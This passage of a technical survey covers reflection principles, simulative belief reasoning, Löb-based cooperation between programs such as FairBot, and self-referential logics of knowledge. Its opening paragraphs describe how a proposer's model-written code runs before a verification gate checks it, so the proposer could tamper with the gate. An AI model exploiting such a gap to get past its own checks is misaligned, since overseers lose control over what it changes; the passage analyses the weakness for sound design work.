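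To process a proposal, the software runs Lean on text the language model has written, and any harmful commands in that text take effect before the proposal reaches the gate. Amin describes this part as a demonstration and not a security boundary, and no machine-checked theorem covers the whole program. The suggester-verifier robot has the same weakness, because line 2 runs untrusted code before line 3 has checked anything. A proof that line 3 is correct is of little use if the suggester can alter line 3 while it is running.

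A program can also change the gate's criteria, but only through a second gate one level up, whose criteria can change only through a third, and so on. A program therefore cannot loosen a gate by getting permission from that same gate. Amin's open questions for such systems include the theory of iterated reflection and which combinations of substrate and gate can never work.

A companion program, *climber*, applies the design to a proof system. Its proposer suggests new axiom schemas, each with a proof in Lean that all its instances are true. This is a small version of the extensible prover that Fallenstein and Kumar suggested, in which a new checker needs a proof that whatever it accepts is true. The starting theory, T₀, is a simple propositional logic with an extra symbol, □, for provability in T₀. Lean proves that T₀ is sound, so the gate admits the schema □φ → φ. The enlarged theory proves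 the consistency of T₀, which T₀ does not prove.

The last fact resembles Gödel's theorem but has a much simpler explanation. Unlike PA, T₀ cannot describe its own proofs, and it has no axioms about □, so it cannot prove anything informative about provability. The program stops after one step because its □ always refers to T₀, and reflection for the enlarged theory would need a new symbol. At each further step, Lean would have to prove that the latest theory was sound, so the whole series would depend on the soundness of Lean's own logic.

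The developer emberian likewise reports that in *svenvs*, a project that allows changes to a prover only when they are backed by proofs, the step certifying a logically stronger successor is still an assumption.

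## Inferring another agent's beliefs by running its reasoning

An observer who knows some of the robot's beliefs may want to work out others. Suppose she knows it believes that every square of the table is dry and that the charger is on square 4. To find out whether it also believes that the charger is on a dry square, she can give both sentences to a copy of its reasoning program and see whether the copy concludes that it is. AI researchers call this simulative reasoning.

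### Theories as data in FOL

To simulate the robot, the observer must keep its beliefs separate from her own, because some of its beliefs may be false. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) described FOL, a program that could hold several theories at once and switch between them. Each theory is a data structure that contains a language, a list of facts, and what Weyhrauch called a simulation structure.

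A simulation structure is the part of a model that a computer can calculate. The user builds it by semantic attachment, which links symbols of the language to programs, such as "+" to an addition program and "<" to a comparison program. FOL can then evaluate 2 + 3 < 2 by running these programs, without using any axioms about numbers. In one of Weyhrauch's examples, the only numerals with attachments are 2 and 3, so FOL cannot evaluate 5 < 2. It can still find that 2 + 3 < 2 is false, because the addition program returns the number 5, which the comparison program can handle.

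FOL also has a theory about theories, called META, whose objects are formulas, proofs and facts. The programs to attach to META's symbols are FOL's existing code for handling formulas.

A command called REFLECT carries results from META back to the theory it describes. Weyhrauch illustrates it with the equation n + 2 = 7. FOL can solve this within arithmetic, using lemmas about subtraction. Alternatively, the user can tell META what a linear equation looks like, how to calculate its solution, and that one may assert the solution as a theorem. REFLECT then works as follows:

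1. It switches to META and creates a constant that stands for the fact n + 2 = 7.
2. It applies the general statement about linear equations to this constant.
3. It evaluates the result by running the attached programs, and obtains "the formula n = 5 is a theorem".
4. It switches back and adds n = 5 to the facts of arithmetic, under the same assumption as the original equation.

The last step uses the reflection rule to go from "this formula is a theorem" to the formula itself. The user had asserted the general statement about equations without proving it, so a mistake in it could have made FOL accept a false solution. Weyhrauch pointed out that the user could instead tell FOL to construct an ordinary proof of each solution.

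The observer could set up one theory for the robot's beliefs and another for her own, then run the robot's reasoning in the first. But she could not add the results to her own facts, as REFLECT does, unless she had reason to think they were true.

### Describing an agent's proofs or running them

Konolige at first had the observer reason explicitly about the agent's proofs. The agent's beliefs are sentences of an object language, and the observer's language describes that language's inference rules, such as "q follows from p and p → q by modus ponens". To show that the agent can reach a conclusion, the observer proves that the conclusion is provable from the agent's beliefs.

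The wise-man puzzle, which Konolige used as a test, calls for this kind of reasoning. In a version with two men, a king paints a white spot on each man's forehead and tells them both that at least one spot is white. Each man can see only the other's spot. The king asks Adam whether he knows the colour of his own spot, and Adam says no. Ben can now work out the colour of his:

1. Suppose Ben's spot is black.
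2. Adam can see it, so he believes that Ben's spot is black. He also believes that at least one spot is white.
3. "Adam's spot is white" is provable from these two beliefs, so Adam believes it.
4. But Adam said he did not know. Ben's spot is therefore white.

Step 3 assumes that Adam's rules are strong enough for this proof. If Adam could not reason by elimination, he would answer no whatever he saw, and Ben would learn nothing from his answer. A theory that makes everyone logically omniscient cannot represent such an Adam, but Konolige's can. In the version with three men, Carl has to work out what Ben would have concluded about Adam's reasoning.

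In *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, Haas (1983) objected that this method makes proofs far too long. If the agent's proof has five steps and the observer needs ten steps to describe each one, the observer's proof has 50 steps. It has 500 if the observer, like Carl, is reasoning about one agent's reasoning about another.

Simulating an agent's reasoning takes much less work than deriving its beliefs from an axiom about belief. Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Xavier, who believes that Mike is tall, that Sue is short if Mike is tall, and that Sue is clever if she is short. A program that simulates Xavier removes "Xavier believes" from all three sentences, applies modus ponens twice to get "Sue is clever", and puts "Xavier believes" back in front. The work of removing and restoring "Xavier believes" does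 not grow with the number of steps in between. If the program instead uses an axiom that people believe what follows from their beliefs by modus ponens, it needs the right instance of the axiom and two applications of modus ponens for each one of Xavier's.

An observer can simulate an agent's reasoning without knowing exactly which sentences the agent believes. She may know only that the robot knows which square the charger is on, without knowing the square herself. For such cases, Haas invented a new name, say c, and simulated the robot with the sentence "the charger is on square c". If the simulation proves something about c, the robot can prove the same thing about the actual square, because replacing a constant throughout a proof with another name yields another valid proof.

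Haas's "Reflection Schema" is the axiom schema that brings such results into the observer's logic. Each instance states that a certain proof is correct, and a program accepts the instance only after checking that proof. Despite its name, the schema does not state that provable sentences are true, so it is not a reflection principle in the sense used so far.

### Belief machines

Neither approach makes clear when simulation gives the right answer. In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) set out to determine this for any reasoning program, not just one that applies rules of logic.

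In their sense, an agent believes whatever it can see to be true without conscious effort, given what it has learned. Most people believe that 12 is not a prime number, even if they have never thought about it. They do not have a belief about whether 97 is prime until they have worked it out. A belief machine is a model of the memory and automatic inference behind such effortless answers. It has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀, and two functions that always finish:

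- **TELL(S, φ)** is the state the machine enters if it receives the sentence φ while in state S.
- **ASK(S, φ)** is the machine's answer, yes or no, to the query φ in state S.

The agent believes φ if its machine is in a state where the answer to φ is yes. TELL does not have to produce a belief, since the machine may reject the sentence. The machine may also give up old beliefs to make room for the sentence. TELL(S₀, φ₁, …, φₙ) is the state of a fresh machine after it receives φ₁ to φₙ in order.

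The simulative inference rule has two premises:

1. The agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ.
2. ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, …, φₙ), ψ) = yes.

The conclusion is that the agent believes ψ. The observer establishes the second premise by running the machine, much as FOL evaluates a formula by running attached programs.

Kaplan and Schubert describe a simple machine that stores a list of clauses, each of which is a basic statement or several joined by "or". ASK breaks a query into clauses and answers yes if each one follows from some single stored clause. To simulate the robot in our opening example, the observer takes a fresh copy of this machine and tells it "every square is dry" and "the charger is on square 4". She then asks it about "the charger is on square 4 and square 4 is dry", which ASK breaks into two clauses. "The charger is on square 4" is on the list, and "square 4 is dry" is a special case of "every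 square is dry". The answer is yes, so she concludes that the robot believes the query.

This machine never combines two stored clauses. If it received A and A → B, it would not believe B, although a person might infer B at once. But it can revise its beliefs. Suppose it learns that the charger is on square 4 and, later, that square 4 is dry. It then receives "either the charger is not on square 4, or square 4 is not dry". This contradicts its beliefs, so it discards the older one, that the charger is on square 4, and accepts the new sentence.

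### Why the rule is sound

The robot has probably learned many things the observer doesn't know about. Some of these might have stopped it from believing ψ, even though a fresh machine would believe ψ after receiving φ₁ to φₙ. Kaplan and Schubert proved that this cannot happen if the machine satisfies three constraints.

A machine accepts a sentence monotonically if it comes to believe the sentence without giving up any earlier belief. It accepts a sequence of sentences monotonically if it accepts each one in turn this way.

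| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | If the machine receives a sentence it already believes, its set of beliefs does not change. |
| Finite basis | For every state, there is a finite sequence that a fresh machine accepts monotonically and that gives it the same beliefs as in that state. |
| Commutativity | If the machine accepts a sequence monotonically, it also accepts the same sentences monotonically in any other order, and ends up with the same beliefs. |

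Suppose that the robot is in state S and believes φ₁ to φₙ, and that a fresh machine believes ψ after receiving these sentences. The proof shows that the robot believes ψ too:

1. By the finite basis constraint, there are sentences χ₁ to χₘ that would give a fresh machine exactly the robot's beliefs, without any retractions along the way.
2. These beliefs include φ₁ to φₙ. By closure, the machine could receive φ₁ to φₙ after χ₁ to χₘ without any change in its beliefs.
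3. By commutativity, the machine could instead receive φ₁ to φₙ first and χ₁ to χₘ afterwards. It would still accept every sentence monotonically and end up with the robot's beliefs.
4. In this order, the machine believes ψ once it has received φ₁ to φₙ, because that is what the observer found in her simulation.
5. It gives up nothing while receiving χ₁ to χₘ, so it still believes ψ at the end. Its beliefs are then the same as the robot's, so the robot believes ψ.

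The sentences χ₁ to χₘ do not have to be the ones the robot received. The robot may have accepted some sentences and later retracted them, as the example machine does. It is enough that some history without retractions would have led to the same beliefs.

The example machine satisfies all three constraints. TELL does nothing if the machine already believes the sentence, which gives closure. The stored list is a finite basis. ASK's answers do not depend on the order of the list, so the order of the inputs matters only when they contradict each other, a case commutativity does not cover.

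### What goes wrong without each constraint

**Without closure.** Suppose the robot believes every sentence its machine has received and whatever follows from these by a single use of modus ponens. The machine has received A, A → B and B → C, so the robot believes B but not C, which would take two steps. The observer knows that the robot believes B and B → C. She gives these two sentences to a fresh copy of the machine, which reaches C in one step, and wrongly concludes that the robot believes C. Closure fails because receiving B as an input would lead the robot to believe C, even though it already believes B.

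Kaplan and Schubert describe a machine that believes the sentences it has received, and also believes "I do not believe φ" whenever its answer to φ is no. The robot has received "the charger is on square 4" and "square 4 is dry", but the observer knows only that it believes the first. She simulates the robot by giving that sentence to a fresh machine, which answers yes to "I do not believe that square 4 is dry", even though the robot does believe it is dry. A machine like this has no finite basis, because in its initial state it believes that it does not believe square 4 is dry, and a sequence that requires no retractions could never remove that belief.

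**Without commutativity.** Suppose a machine believes the sentences it has received and ignores any it already believes. If it has heard that there is a charger on square 4, it also assumes that the charger works, unless it has heard that the power is off. The robot learned that the power was off and then that there was a charger. The observer, who knows only that the robot believes there is a charger, simulates it and wrongly concludes that it believes the charger works. This machine satisfies closure and has a finite basis for every state. But it accepts the two sentences monotonically only if it hears about the power first, because in the other order it has to give up the belief that the charger works.

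In everyday reasoning, people often make assumptions and drop them when they learn more. Kaplan and Schubert note that a machine that draws tentative conclusions and later retracts them cannot satisfy both commutativity and the finite basis constraint. In a separate paper, Kaplan gave a different form of simulation that is sound for some of these machines.

The closure example applies to the robot on the table if its proof-proposing component stops after a minute. The component may then find a proof of C from B but not from the axioms that led to B. An observer who gave B to a fresh copy would credit the robot with a conclusion it could not have reached within the minute. The proposing component therefore cannot be part of the robot's belief machine. If the robot believes only the sentences whose proofs its checker has accepted, its belief machine is a stored list, and simulating it adds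 nothing to what the observer put in.

### Incompleteness and a restricted completeness theorem

Soundness guarantees that the observer's conclusions are correct, but she may not be able to reach every correct conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert prove that for some belief machines, no set of inference rules is complete. One example is a very simple machine that believes only the sentences it has received.

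Suppose the observer learns that, for every object in the world, this machine has some name for the object and believes that it is dry. The machine can have received only finitely many sentences, so there are only finitely many objects. If she also knows that every object is smaller than some other object, with "smaller" obeying the usual laws of order, then there must be infinitely many objects, and her information is contradictory. No complete set of rules exists for detecting every contradiction of this kind, because it would give her a general method for deciding whether a theory has a finite model, and therefore whether a given program ever halts, which is impossible.

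The trouble comes from statements that an agent has a certain belief about every object. Kaplan and Schubert show that without such statements, two additions make their rules sufficient to derive a contradiction from any sentence that cannot be true.

Simulation also has a negative form. If a fresh machine receives φ₁ to φₙ and ends up not believing one of them, the observer may conclude that no agent with the same kind of machine believes them all. The example machine gives up "the charger is on square 4" when it receives the negation of that sentence, so no agent with this machine believes both.

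The other addition is a rule for unknown names, which resembles Haas's use of the invented constant c. The rule requires a fourth constraint, because a belief machine may treat certain names specially. For example, a machine with built-in knowledge of the number 15 might draw conclusions from "the box weighs 15 kilos" that it would not draw from "the box weighs c kilos". The constraint requires an unlimited supply of ordinary names that the machine does not treat specially.

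### Comparison with Konolige's deduction model

In Konolige's deduction model, an agent believes everything it can derive from its base beliefs by repeatedly applying its rules. Simulation is sound for every agent in this model.

Kaplan and Schubert argue that few real programs form beliefs by applying a set of rules exhaustively. Most have a control mechanism that determines which rule to try next and when to stop, and some use maps or graphs instead of sentences. One might still find a set of rules that would produce the same beliefs if applied exhaustively, but these would not be the program's own rules.

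Konolige proposed a way to represent an agent that stops reasoning after a fixed number of steps. Each belief has a label recording how many steps it took to derive, and the agent's rules don't apply once the total exceeds the limit. Kaplan and Schubert object that the labels have no clear meaning as beliefs, and that the rules are then unsound on any ordinary reading.

The deduction model also does not describe what happens when an agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs. The new sentence just joins the base beliefs, and the agent then believes a contradiction. A belief machine can drop an old belief or reject the new one.

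Even among machines that accept everything they receive, Kaplan and Schubert found one that satisfies all their constraints but matches no finite set of Konolige's rules. When it receives sentence number i, it acquires infinitely many extra beliefs if program number i halts, and none if it runs forever. If finitely many rules could produce the same beliefs, one could find all the programs that never halt by watching for cases where the rules stop producing new beliefs, but no procedure can find them all. The example is artificial, and the difference disappears if one allows infinitely many rules. For practical purposes, the model's ability to represent belief revision and control mechanisms matters more.

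Konolige's logic is complete for every choice of rules, an apparent advantage that depends on allowing infinitely many base beliefs. In the example about dry objects, his model avoids the contradiction by letting the agent store infinitely many sentences, which no real agent can do.

With the more general model, simulation is no longer automatically sound, so someone has to check that the program in question satisfies the constraints. This extra check seems acceptable, because a program that violates the constraints would not fit the deduction model either.

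### What the agent believes and what is true

Suppose the robot's belief machine can apply modus ponens. The robot believes that the table is five squares wide, and that if it is five squares wide then square 5 is safe to drive on. The table is actually four squares wide. The observer simulates the robot and correctly concludes that it believes square 5 is safe, so she can predict that it may drive off the edge. If she dropped the words "the robot believes" from her conclusion, she would wrongly conclude that square 5 is safe.

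The soundness theorem for simulation guarantees that the robot has the belief, but not that the belief is true. To get from "John believes that gold is an element" to "gold is an element", Haas needs the premise that everything John believes is true and an axiom linking the truth of the sentence "gold is an element" to gold's being an element. A reflection principle for F plays the same role for beliefs that the robot has proved in F, but it does not help with the robot's mistaken belief about the width of the table. If the width is an axiom of F, F is unsound and some instance of the reflection schema is false. If the width came from a camera, the belief is not a theorem of F, and the schema does not cover it.

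A reflection principle also does not show what the robot believes. The HOL4 theorem in an earlier section implies that if inner HOL proves the robot's plan is safe, then the plan is safe, but the robot may not have found that proof.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ | The agent believes ψ | The observer's copy behaves like the agent's machine and meets the constraints |
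| Reflection | F proves ψ | ψ | F is sound |

An observer can use simulation and then reflection. If simulation shows that the robot believes ψ, and she knows that the robot believes only theorems of F, then reflection for F gives her ψ. She can't infer ψ this way if she doesn't know that the robot believes only theorems of F, or if she doesn't accept reflection for F.

### One machine for all agents, and only automatic inference

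Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have belief machines with the same behaviour, so any difference in their beliefs comes from what they have learned. This is accurate for robots built to the same design, and they also consider it a reasonable first approximation for people. They note that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a machine can learn new methods of inference from its inputs. When the machines are only similar, Kaplan and Schubert recommend treating the result of a simulation as a default conclusion that other evidence can override.

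Barnden treats all simulation of people this way and looks for the overriding evidence in ordinary language. If someone says that Xavier "hadn't brought the ideas together in his mind", we should not credit Xavier with a conclusion that depends on combining them, even if our simulation reaches it easily.

The rule's other main limit is that it covers only effortless inference, while an observer often wants to know what an agent will conclude after some thought. In Haas's method, the observer predicts that John will reach a conclusion if he is trying to answer the question and she has already proved the answer from his beliefs. She can also estimate how long John will need, since he should take no longer than she did. This method does not require closure, as Kaplan and Schubert point out, but the observer needs to know that John is working on the question.

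The method also assumes that the observer is not much better at finding proofs than John. Haas gives the example of a mathematics teacher who can prove from the axiom of choice that every set can be well-ordered. She should not expect her students to see this as soon as they accept the axiom. A robot simulating a more capable successor would make the opposite error and miss conclusions that the successor would reach.

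### Agents that simulate each other

So far the observer has been outside the robot's world, and the robot has not been thinking about her. In the Botworld prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets $2 if both robots give their items away and $1 if both keep them. But each robot earns its player $1 more by keeping its item, whatever the other robot does.

Suppose the robots can read each other's programs, and each simulates the other and gives its item away only if the other would do the same. Neither ever decides, because the first robot runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end. The constraints on belief machines exclude this case, because ASK must always finish. A time limit does not help much, because if each robot keeps its item when the time runs out, both will keep their items even though both were willing to give.

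A robot could instead compare programs and give only if the other program is an exact copy of its own. This comparison always finishes, but a single extra space in the other program would prevent cooperation.

Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced simulation with proof search. Their program FairBot gives if it finds a proof that the other program will give to it, and otherwise keeps. Two FairBots that search for proofs in the same system F both give. Let G be the sentence "both robots give", and let □ again mean "provable in F":

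1. F can describe both programs, so it proves that each robot gives if "the other robot gives" is provable.
2. If □G holds, then "the first robot gives" and "the second robot gives" are both provable.
3. By lines 1 and 2, F proves □G → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, F proves G.
5. Each robot therefore finds a proof that the other will give, and gives.

In an earlier section, an engineer added □φ → φ as an axiom for an unsafe plan, and by Löb's theorem the plan could then be proved safe. Here F proves □G → G without such an axiom, because the robots act on proofs and so make G true if it is provable. Neither robot has to trust the other's reasoning or its own.

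The argument also works for two FairBots written by different people in different programming languages, because it requires only that each robot gives when it has a suitable proof. If F is sound, FairBot never gives to a robot that keeps.

FairBot gives to a program that gives to everyone, which its player might regret. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It gives only if PA proves that the other program will give to it, and PA with the axiom Con(PA) proves that the other program would keep its item against a program that always keeps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but keeps its item against a program that always gives. The extra axiom is necessary because PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and FairBot would give to a program that always keeps.

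These programs are idealised, because an unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find, so FairBot would need some way to determine that no proof exists. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, studied robots that search only proofs of up to k characters and keep their items if they find none.

A proof about a search does not need to repeat the search, so these robots need not fail the way simulators with a time limit do. Such a simulator would have to follow a computation as long as its own and still have time left over. Writing the number k takes only about as many characters as k has digits, so the statement that a proof of at most k characters exists is short even when k is large. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes proof lengths into account, and showed that two bounded FairBots cooperate if k is large enough.

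*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) keeps simulation but ensures that it ends. It proposes a robot that gives at once with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other robot and copies its choice. When two such robots meet, each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end and is about a hundred programs long on average. The last program gives, and every program before it copies that choice, so both robots give. Against this robot, one that always keeps its item would receive an item in only one game in a hundred on average.

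This method needs no theorem prover, but it does not extend directly to three robots. Each robot would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, so the number of programs could grow faster than the 1 per cent chance of stopping reduces it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) generalises the method to any number of players. If the programs share random numbers, the method can support essentially any outcome in which every player does better than they could guarantee on their own. The paper also proves that simulation-based programs cannot achieve all of these outcomes without shared random numbers.

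## Consistent theories of an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs

A robot that reasons about its own decisions needs beliefs about its own beliefs, such as "I know where the charger is". Most logics of knowledge and belief express these with an operator that turns a sentence φ into "the robot knows φ", just as "not" turns φ into ¬φ. One can instead use a predicate that applies to the quotation ⌜φ⌝, as Prov does. In a logic with arithmetic, Gödel's method then produces sentences that are each about whether the robot knows that same sentence. With an operator, such sentences exist only if someone adds them.

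Once they are available, some principles that seem obvious for knowledge contradict each other.

### The knower paradox

Paul Gorbow's *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (2025) attempts to resolve two paradoxes from the 1960s. The simpler one, which Richard Montague published in 1963, needs only two principles. Let Kφ mean "the robot knows φ".

- **Truth.** Kφ → φ, for every sentence φ.
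- **Necessitation.** If the logic proves φ, it also proves Kφ.

Let N be the sentence "the robot does not know this sentence", so that the logic proves N ↔ ¬KN.

1. By the truth principle, KN → N.
2. By the construction of N, N → ¬KN.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give KN → ¬KN, and therefore ¬KN.
4. By the construction of N, line 3 gives N.
5. The logic has now proved N, so by necessitation it proves KN, which contradicts line 3.

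If "knows" means "can prove in F", the truth principle is the local reflection schema for F. The observer who adopted F₁ accepts that schema and can follow lines 1 to 4, but she cannot take the next step, as with the proof of Löb's theorem. In effect, she has given up necessitation. The engineer who built F* kept both principles, and F* was inconsistent.

David Kaplan and Montague's earlier paradox, from 1960, replaces necessitation with two weaker assumptions: that the robot knows each instance of the truth principle, and that it knows whatever PA can derive from something it knows. Let M be the sentence "the robot knows that this sentence is false", so that M ↔ K¬M.

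1. PA proves (K¬M → ¬M) → ¬M. If M held, then K¬M would hold too, and K¬M → ¬M would give ¬M, so M would refute itself.
2. The robot knows K¬M → ¬M, an instance of the truth principle.
3. By lines 1 and 2, the robot knows ¬M.
4. By the construction of M, line 3 gives M.
5. By the truth principle, line 3 also gives ¬M.

So denying that the robot knows everything the logic proves does not help much, because the contradiction already follows if the robot knows some arithmetic and knows that its knowledge is true.

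### Löb's theorem in S4, S5 and KD45

Beliefs can be false, so a logic of belief can drop the truth principle and require only that the agent's beliefs be consistent. The table lists the principles of three standard logics, where B means "believes" or "knows". Philosophers and computer scientists commonly use S4 or S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

| Principle | Statement | S4 | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
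| Distribution | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| Necessitation | If the logic proves φ, it proves Bφ | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | Bφ → φ | yes | yes | no |
| Consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | follows | follows | yes |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | yes | follows | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | no | yes | yes |

In S5, positive introspection follows in three steps:

1. By the truth principle, B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, so Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ.
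2. By negative introspection for the sentence ¬Bφ, ¬B¬Bφ → B¬B¬Bφ.
3. Negative introspection for φ is equivalent to ¬B¬Bφ → Bφ. By necessitation and distribution, B¬B¬Bφ → BBφ.

Chaining these implications together gives Bφ → BBφ.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that all three logics become inconsistent if the agent can form the sentence L used in the proof of Löb's theorem, which satisfies L ↔ (BL → φ). The rest of that proof uses only distribution, necessitation and positive introspection, which each of these logics has. So if L is available and one of them proves Bφ → φ, it also proves φ.

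When S4 and S5 are combined with arithmetic, the truth principle gives Bφ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem both logics prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. KD45 lacks the truth principle, but its consistency principle also leads to a contradiction. With arithmetic, KD45 proves ¬(0 = 1) and, by necessitation, B¬(0 = 1). The consistency principle then gives ¬B(0 = 1), the agent's version of Con(F). As in the earlier proof of Gödel's second theorem, 0 = 1 follows by Löb's theorem.

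Negative introspection, which this derivation doesn't use, causes a separate problem. It makes a KD45 agent believe "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ. If the agent believes φ, it believes the implication because it believes the conclusion. If it doesn't believe φ, it believes that it doesn't, so it takes the premise to be false and again believes the implication. Löb's theorem also holds in the form B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ, so the agent believes everything. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in a logic by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

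Without sentences like L, all these logics are consistent, so one could leave such sentences out. Ahrenbach objects that people can think about them and that advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. He also points out that game theorists often add common knowledge to these logics, and that the usual definition of common knowledge refers to itself.

A robot that believes exactly the theorems of a consistent formal system F satisfies distribution, necessitation and positive introspection, but not negative introspection. The robot can never prove that a given sentence φ is unprovable in F. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if F proved ¬□φ, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

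### Konolige's introspective agents

In 1992 Konolige asked which reflection principles an ideally introspective agent could have. These principles link a sentence with the claim that the agent believes it. His agent starts from some premises and ends with a "stable" set of beliefs, which includes all its logical consequences. The set contains "I believe φ" for every φ in it, and "I do not believe φ" for every φ outside it.

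A stable set can still contain beliefs the agent has no good reason to hold. For example, if the agent's only premise is "p or q", one stable set contains p. In the 1980s, Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic therefore required every belief to follow from the premises and assumptions about what the agent does and does not believe.

That requirement lets a belief support itself. Suppose the robot's only premise is "if I believe that my plan is safe, it is safe". In Moore's logic, the robot may assume that it believes the plan is safe, infer that the plan is safe, and so confirm the assumption. This resembles the result of Löb's theorem, although this language has no self-referential sentences. Konolige allowed only assumptions about what the agent does not believe, so the robot concludes that it does not believe the plan is safe.

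If the agent's beliefs about its beliefs are not nested, two rules are the weakest principles that guarantee a stable set. One lets the agent infer anything that follows from its beliefs by propositional logic, and the other lets it infer "I believe φ" from φ. The strongest acceptable system is KD45. Konolige found no practical difference between KD45 and the two rules, because the extra axioms do not lead to any interesting new reasoning.

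He excluded the truth principle, since an agent's beliefs may be false, but allowed it as a premise about a particular sentence. In his example, an agent believes that the copier is broken, and that the copier must be working if the agent doesn't believe the repairman has arrived. So the agent must believe that the repairman has arrived. But nothing in the premises implies that he has, so no acceptable set of beliefs exists. With the extra premise "if I believe that the repairman has arrived, then he has", the agent can conclude that he has.

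Konolige's agents can use KD45 without contradiction because they cannot form the sentence N. If they could, no consistent stable set would exist. If N were in the set, the set would also contain "I believe N" and "I do not believe N", which follows from N. If N were not in the set, the set would contain "I do not believe N", and N follows from that, so N would have to be in the set after all.

### Giving up positive introspection

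Ahrenbach wants agents that can form sentences like L, so he gives up positive introspection instead. He proposes two logics, each with a knowledge operator K and a belief operator B. Knowledge satisfies distribution, truth and necessitation. Belief satisfies distribution and consistency, and the agent believes whatever it knows. Each logic adds one further condition:

- In **LSED-R**, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
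- In **LSED-S**, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

LSED stands for "Löb-safe epistemic doxastic" logic, which has a "reasonable" version and a "supported" version, LSED-S. The condition in LSED-S is weaker than the one in the reasonable version, because an agent that knew it didn't know φ would also believe that it didn't know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition Bφ → BKφ because it would make the agent regard all its beliefs as knowledge and would restore positive introspection, and with it Löb's theorem.

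Neither logic proves Löb's theorem, but both keep the truth principle and necessitation for knowledge. Montague's paradox needs only these two principles and the sentence N, which is L with B replaced by K and φ replaced by 0 = 1. Both logics are therefore inconsistent for the agents Ahrenbach designed them for. His proofs of safety rely on ordinary possible-worlds models, which need not contain a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". Repairing the logics would also require restricting the truth principle or necessitation.

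### Gorbow's theory of knowledge and truth

Gorbow uses a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence, including sentences about knowledge. He changes how the truth principle is written. "Whatever an agent knows is true" is a claim about truth, so he adds a truth predicate T and writes:

for every sentence φ, Kφ → Tφ.

Recovering Montague's version, Kφ → φ, would also require Tφ → φ. Gorbow's theory of truth is Friedman and Sheard's system FS, which has rules for inferring Tφ from φ and φ from Tφ. Like the reflection rule, these apply only to theorems, not to assumptions. In Montague's paradox, KN is an assumption. It implies TN, but the second rule can't then be used to infer N.

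The theory has two layers. The lower one, called DCB for "deductively closed belief", adds a belief predicate to PA, with two main axioms:

- Every agent's beliefs are closed under modus ponens.
- Every agent believes every theorem of DCB.

Gorbow calls the second of these a reflection axiom. It is part of the system it describes, so he constructs it by Gödel's method. It lets one infer from the provability of φ that φ is believed, whereas □φ → φ lets one infer φ itself, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. Agents who believe exactly the theorems of DCB satisfy both axioms, but so do agents who believe every sentence.

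The upper layer, KT, adds FS and the new truth principle, and the predicate now stands for knowledge. KT proves that DCB is consistent, because if DCB proved 0 = 1, every agent would know that 0 = 1, and so 0 = 1 would be true. Gorbow cannot extend the reflection axiom to all theorems of KT, because KT would then prove its own consistency in the same way. Necessitation still holds in KT as a rule for each theorem.

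KT has two notable costs. It is inconsistent with positive introspection for all sentences, by an argument that again uses N:

1. Suppose KN. By positive introspection, KKN.
2. The agents also know that N implies ¬KN, so K¬KN.
3. They therefore know a contradiction. By the new truth principle, the contradiction is true, which FS refutes.
4. So ¬KN, which gives N, and by necessitation KN.

Gorbow offers a different formulation of positive introspection that is consistent with KT.

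The other drawback comes from FS, which is ω-inconsistent. For some formula φ(n) about truth, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also proves that φ(n) is false for some n. The theorems of KT therefore cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Gorbow replies that each proof uses only finitely many axioms, and that every finite part of KT is true of the ordinary numbers under a suitable interpretation of truth and knowledge. To find one, he starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses it to evaluate all sentences, and takes the results as the next guess. Each finite part of KT holds after enough revisions.

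Other philosophers, including C. Anthony Anderson and Walter Dean, have restricted necessitation. Anderson also divides knowledge into levels, where the axioms for each level apply only to sentences about lower levels. Gorbow finds such levels hard to justify, and they rule out useful definitions that refer to themselves.

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Belief as provability in F | The truth and consistency principles as theorems, and negative introspection |
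| Levels of knowledge | A single notion of knowledge that applies to all sentences |
| Konolige | Self-referential sentences |
| Ahrenbach | Positive introspection, but N still causes a contradiction |
| Gorbow | The step from Tφ to φ under an assumption, positive introspection for all sentences, and ω-consistency |

Gorbow's theory seems the best of these for agents that must reason about self-referential sentences. The first row is true of a robot whose beliefs are the theorems of F.

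### Common knowledge

Two robots have common knowledge that the charger is free if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Gorbow avoids the infinite list with a definition that refers to itself. For a given group of agents, C(φ) is a formula for which

C(φ) ↔ every agent in the group believes φ and believes C(φ).

In DCB this defines common belief. If C(φ) holds, each robot believes φ and believes C(φ). Since its beliefs are closed under deduction, it also believes that both robots believe φ, and so on for the rest of the list.

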